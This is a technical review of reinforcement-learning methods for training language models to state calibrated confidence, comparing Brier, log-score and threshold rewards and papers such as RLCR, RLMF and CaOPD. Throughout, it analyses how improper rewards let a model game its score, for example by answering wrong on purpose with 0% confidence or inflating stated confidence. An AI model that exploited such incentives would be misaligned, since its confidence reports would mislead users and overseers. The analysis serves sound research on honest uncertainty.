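Making the reward depend on correctness isn't enough to fix this. If a right answer earns $q$ and a wrong one loses $q$, the average reward is

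$$pq - (1-p)q = (2p-1)\,q$$

With $p = 0.6$, the honest report of 0.6 earns 0.12 on average, but a report of 1 earns 0.2. The best report is 1 if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0 if it is more likely wrong. Every reward that is linear in $q$ has this fault, including the one in PPO-C.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive, because no report has a better expected score than the true probability. In the standard definition, which Band, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, a rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes this stricter test. Its expected penalty is

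$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Under the Brier score, a model that reports confidence $q$ in an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average penalty of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the average penalty is lowest when $q = p$. Reporting 0.95 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right adds 0.0625 to the average penalty.

### Why correctness has to be in the reward

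The Brier penalty alone has a loophole when the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. If the model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right, its average penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT close the loophole with a method they call RLCR, which adds a point for a right answer:

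$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

The average reward is then $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which is still highest when the report is honest ($q = p$). An honest report gets an average reward of $p^2$, so with honest reports, an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to a reward for correctness can favor answers that are less likely to be correct. If a model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises from 0 and is lowest at $p = 1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27.

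| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness with Brier (RLCR) | Correctness with log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores better on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

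Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score, as long as correctness has enough weight. RLCR gives correctness exactly the minimum weight required. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to try to improve calibration, an honest report earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is correct. This is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5, so the model can again do better by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0.

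The log score is a safe reward when the model can't choose what it will be judged on. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements of confidence. A simulated reader used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward was the log of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The question was fixed beforehand, so the model couldn't raise its reward by writing something false on purpose.

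RLCR's formula also has a direct connection to filtering. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk. Imagine a filter that keeps an answer only if $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$, where a right answer that passes earns $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one costs $2t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this gives

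$$\int_0^q 2(z-t)\,dt = 2qz - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2$$

So RLCR trains confidence for every possible filter at once, with equal weight on each.

### What RLCR does to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, which left some without a reliable answer. They then tested the model on held-out questions and six other datasets.

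| Source of confidence | Accuracy, AUROC, ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy, AUROC, ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness, stated | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability | 63.0%, 0.72, 0.36 | 53.9%, 0.60, 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.66, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |

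After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for ranking. RLCR fixed both faults but lowered accuracy by one point. On the other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, half the base model's but still too high to use its stated confidence as weights without checking it.

A developer who only needs to rank answers within the training domain could do without RLCR. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained for correctness ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Those probabilities were too high, but a different threshold would have compensated for that. RLCR's ranking held up much better on unfamiliar questions, though.

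On mathematics, RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the separate classifier ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). A short supervised warm-up raised RLCR's ranking score to 0.78 as well, but lowered its accuracy in other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

RLCR models reason about their uncertainty before stating a number, but this reasoning explains little of the improvement. Without it, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the model trained for correctness to reason the same way only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

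Since these runs began from a base model, they don't show whether RLCR can repair a tuned one. Two later studies used tuned models and got different results on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that RLCR models were 4 to 9 points less accurate than models trained with GRPO for correctness alone, across two models and two tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy with Qwen3-8B, which the first study also used (65.3% against 64.2% on mathematics).

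The formula could cause a loss by giving hard questions less influence on training. If every response to a question states the same confidence $q$, a right response earns only $2q$ more than a wrong one. On a hard question with a confidence of 0.1, the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores some of the lost influence, and the two studies may have differed in such details.

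*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses in a list of three, compared with 0.65 from three separate responses by a model trained with ordinary RLCR, but its first choice was right less often (43% against 55%).

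### Forecasting, and a fault in GRPO

Forecasting is a natural use for the Brier score, because the event is given and the model supplies only a probability. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date and used the negative of its Brier score as the reward.

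| Forecaster, on 1,265 later questions | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 (an older model) | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best result came from ReMax, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed that division from GRPO, the share fell to 7.9%.

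They explain that the division flattens the rare, large penalties that train a model to be cautious. In one example, an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.2 | Reward for 0.1 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event (80%) | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.1, by 0.03 |
| Event (20%) | −0.64 | −0.81 | 0.2, by 0.17 |

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being correct, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast of 0.2 beats the lower one by 0.17 when the answer is correct and trails it by 0.03 when the answer is wrong. The honest forecast does better on average, because 0.2 × 0.17 is more than 0.8 × 0.03. But with two samples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the better score into +1 and the worse into −1, however large the gap. The lower forecast scores better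 four times in five, so the reward is no longer proper and training pushes the model's forecasts towards zero. The same happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together.

RLCR can have this fault when all the responses to a question give the same answer, because they then differ only in confidence. Tuned models often repeat their answers in this way. When such a model gets a type of question right more than half the time, the division pushes its confidence on those questions towards 100%. A developer who wants the benefit of a proper rule should leave the division out.

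### Correctness minus the model's own probability

A related method trains the probabilities with which a model picks an answer, rather than a percentage that it writes. Suppose it chooses from a list of options, picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$, and gets the reward $c_k - p_k$, where $c_k$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show that the average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score, a result they credit to the developer of a small open model called eve-rlcd. Each option's update is its reward times $\nabla \log p_k$, and the model picks the option with probability $p_k$. Since $p_k \nabla \log p_k$ equals $\nabla p_k$, the average update is

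$$\sum_k (c_k-p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\tfrac12\, \nabla \sum_k (c_k - p_k)^2$$

In the earlier example, where answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a plain reward for correctness pushes the probability of A towards 1. With the new reward, it stops rising at 0.6, where both answers have an average reward of zero. Sampled answers are then right only 52% of the time, so the developer has to take the most probable answer when accuracy matters.

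The identity holds only because the model samples its answer from the same probabilities that the reward subtracts, and because the update treats each reward as a fixed number. If the model instead wrote its confidence as a percentage, "correctness minus confidence" would be an improper linear score, because the average reward $p - q$ is highest at a confidence of zero.

Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward. When the right option is known, they apply scoring rules directly, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. The reward is useful when a developer learns only whether the chosen option was right.

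### Scoring against a majority vote

All these methods need true labels, which developers who train on pseudo-labels usually lack. The usual substitute is the majority vote, which *SpeCal* (2026) describes as a representative way to train without labels. A developer could use that vote in place of the true label when computing the Brier score.

Let $v$ be 1 if the response agrees with the vote, and let $a$ be the chance that it does. The earlier proof applies with new letters:

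$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-v)^2\bigr] = (q-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The model now maximizes its expected score by reporting $a$, the probability that its response agrees with the majority vote. Suppose that on some type of question 95% of responses agree with the majority, but the majority is right only 60% of the time. The model learns to state a confidence of 0.95, which is calibrated to the votes but about 35 points higher than its accuracy.

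Adding a point for agreement, as in RLCR, makes this worse because an honest report then earns $a^2$, which is highest when every response is the same. Training would push the model towards unanimity, as ordinary majority rewards do, and also towards stating 100% confidence.

This kind of training could save computing time, because the model learns to state in one response the agreement that would otherwise take dozens of samples to measure. But the stated confidence can't rank answers better than agreement does, except by accident. Where agreement ranks well, as it often does in mathematics, a correction fitted on some labelled questions could map a confidence of 0.95 back to 0.6. On the short factual questions where agreement ranked answers close to chance after tuning, the stated confidence would be close to chance too.

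### Metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google aim to make a model's stated confidence match its "intrinsic" confidence, which they estimate from how consistent its samples are (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, 2026). They call a model faithful when the two match, whether or not its answers are right.

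Their method, RLMF, gives more weight in training to responses that the model judges accurately. The model writes a response with a confidence for each sentence. The researchers compute $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to sample consistency. In a separate prompt, they ask the model to predict that share, $F_{\text{pred}}$. The accuracy of the prediction is

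$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

which is 1 minus a Brier-style penalty. If a response is more faithful than its group's average, RLMF multiplies that part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. It leaves less faithful responses alone. The rest of the reward covers correctness, calibration against the truth and format, so the full method still needs an answer key. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

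| Model | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

These are averages over ten datasets, and Liu and colleagues trained on only one of them. Both starting models had already been tuned, so the gains in faithfulness are relevant to the models most developers use. In the Brier column, which compares sample consistency with the truth, RLMF did better than ordinary training for Qwen but worse for Llama, so greater faithfulness doesn't guarantee that confidence is a better guide to correctness.

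It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-judgment. A prediction that is off by 0.3 still gives a $Z$ of 0.91, so the multiplier is close to 2 for most reasonable predictions. Part of RLMF's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such multiplier, may come from counting faithful responses almost twice.

RLMF has the same weakness as scoring against a vote when used for training on pseudo-labels, because a tuned model that repeats a mistake in every sample and states 100% confidence counts as perfectly faithful.

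### Percentages the model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model writes, and tuned models use very few different ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers had the same few high values as the right ones.

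Under a simplified model of the update, they show why such habits persist. If the model writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the value's average reward and $J$ is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.5 is 0.002. If the model used the two values equally often, the push would be 0.05, or 25 times stronger. The more fixed the habit, the less a proper scoring rule can do about it.

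After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues also report that ECE fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not rise. However, in their final results, AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight mathematics tests after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. The model's tendency to report similar confidence on easy and hard problems seems to limit how much RLCR can improve ranking, but not to prevent improvement.

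CalibSFT adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 80% of the responses are right, a right one gets a target of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

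When RLCR started from CalibSFT, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose to 0.86. On eight general datasets, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. CalibSFT worked less well without reinforcement learning, lowering AUROC on the general datasets from 0.66 to 0.61.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues against using written percentages at all and proposes a differentiable readout of the model's confidence instead. In principle, the gradient of the Brier score can adjust this continuous number directly, so training doesn't depend on the model first writing an unusual value.

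### Rewarding the ranking instead

A developer who filters data by confidence needs scores that separate good answers from bad ones, and training with the Brier score may not be the best way to get them. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measures coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers a confidence threshold can keep with at most 5% of the kept answers wrong. After RLCR on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had a coverage of 0.8%. The model mostly gave round confidence values such as 0.9, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same value.

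One method pools 384 responses to different questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the confidence threshold that meets each of several error limits. It rewards correct answers for having confidence above the threshold and wrong answers for having confidence below it, and the reward grows with the distance from the threshold. Two further rewards encourage the model to vary its confidence scores.

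| Reward, after training on mathematics | Coverage at 5% risk, mathematics | Coverage at 5% risk, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Full method | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Without the threshold rewards | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| Without the reward for spreading over the scale | 20.1% | 13.7% |

Dropping the Brier term barely reduced the benefit, while dropping the threshold rewards removed most of it. The threshold reward is not proper, because with the threshold fixed, the expected reward for an answer that is more likely right than wrong is highest at a confidence of 1. The confidence scores are therefore good for filtering, but a developer would have to recalibrate them before using them as weights.

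The gains were smaller and less consistent for a tuned model, Gemma 4 E2B. After training on HotpotQA, its coverage at 5% risk rose from 0% to 58.2% on HotpotQA but fell from 7.8% to 5.0% on other tasks.

### Learning certainty from a better-informed teacher

Like preference tuning, on-policy distillation can undo good calibration. In this method, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher is often the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues point out that the teacher is justifiably certain because it has seen the solution, but the student learns to sound equally certain without having seen it.

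They report that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their figures are mixed. On science questions, one form of distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 90% to 97%, but accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between them shrank from 59 points to 48. Distillation more clearly damaged how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On tool-use tasks, a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. Most of the other pairs were presumably ties near 100%.

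The proposed fix, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the confidence. It samples several responses from the student, checks them, and sets the student's target confidence to the share that are correct. On the tool-use tasks, this raised the 8.5% to 55.5% and slightly increased accuracy. Average confidence came within a point of accuracy, but ECE was still 0.228, so overconfidence and underconfidence were cancelling out in the average.

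CaOPD gives every response to a question the same target, so it teaches a model which questions are hard, but not which of its responses to a question is right. Where no checker exists, Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest using agreement between samples, which brings back the problem of a model stating 0.95 confidence when the vote is right 60% of the time.

### Using the trained confidence in later training

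There seems to be no clear published case in which researchers trained a model's confidence with a scoring rule and then used that confidence to filter or weight a later round of training. The literature is growing quickly, so an example may exist. Several projects come close:

- Damani and colleagues weighted votes by RLCR's stated confidence, which beat a plain majority vote, but only when answering test questions.
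- Liu and colleagues chose 2,000 training examples by the model's own scores, half from the top and half from the bottom, but collected those scores before reinforcement learning.
- Wang, Lu and colleagues weight majority labels by predicted reliability, but the prediction comes from a small separate classifier.

The coverage figures indicate how many answers such a filter could keep. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, a developer who tolerated 5% wrong labels could have kept 34.7% of the answers to new HotpotQA questions and 12.3% of those on other tasks. With Rodriguez and Rohrbach's rewards, the developer could have kept 74.7% and 23.6%. These are best cases, because finding the right threshold requires questions with known answers.

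Weighting carries a further risk if the model is still learning to state its confidence. Suppose a developer keeps the Brier penalty but also rewards each right answer in proportion to the stated confidence. The average reward is

$$pq - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $q = 1.5p$, up to the limit of 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right now earns most at a stated 90%. To prevent this, the developer can take the confidence from a frozen copy of the model, which the new reward can't influence. Like any fixed predictor, though, the frozen copy will gradually go out of date.
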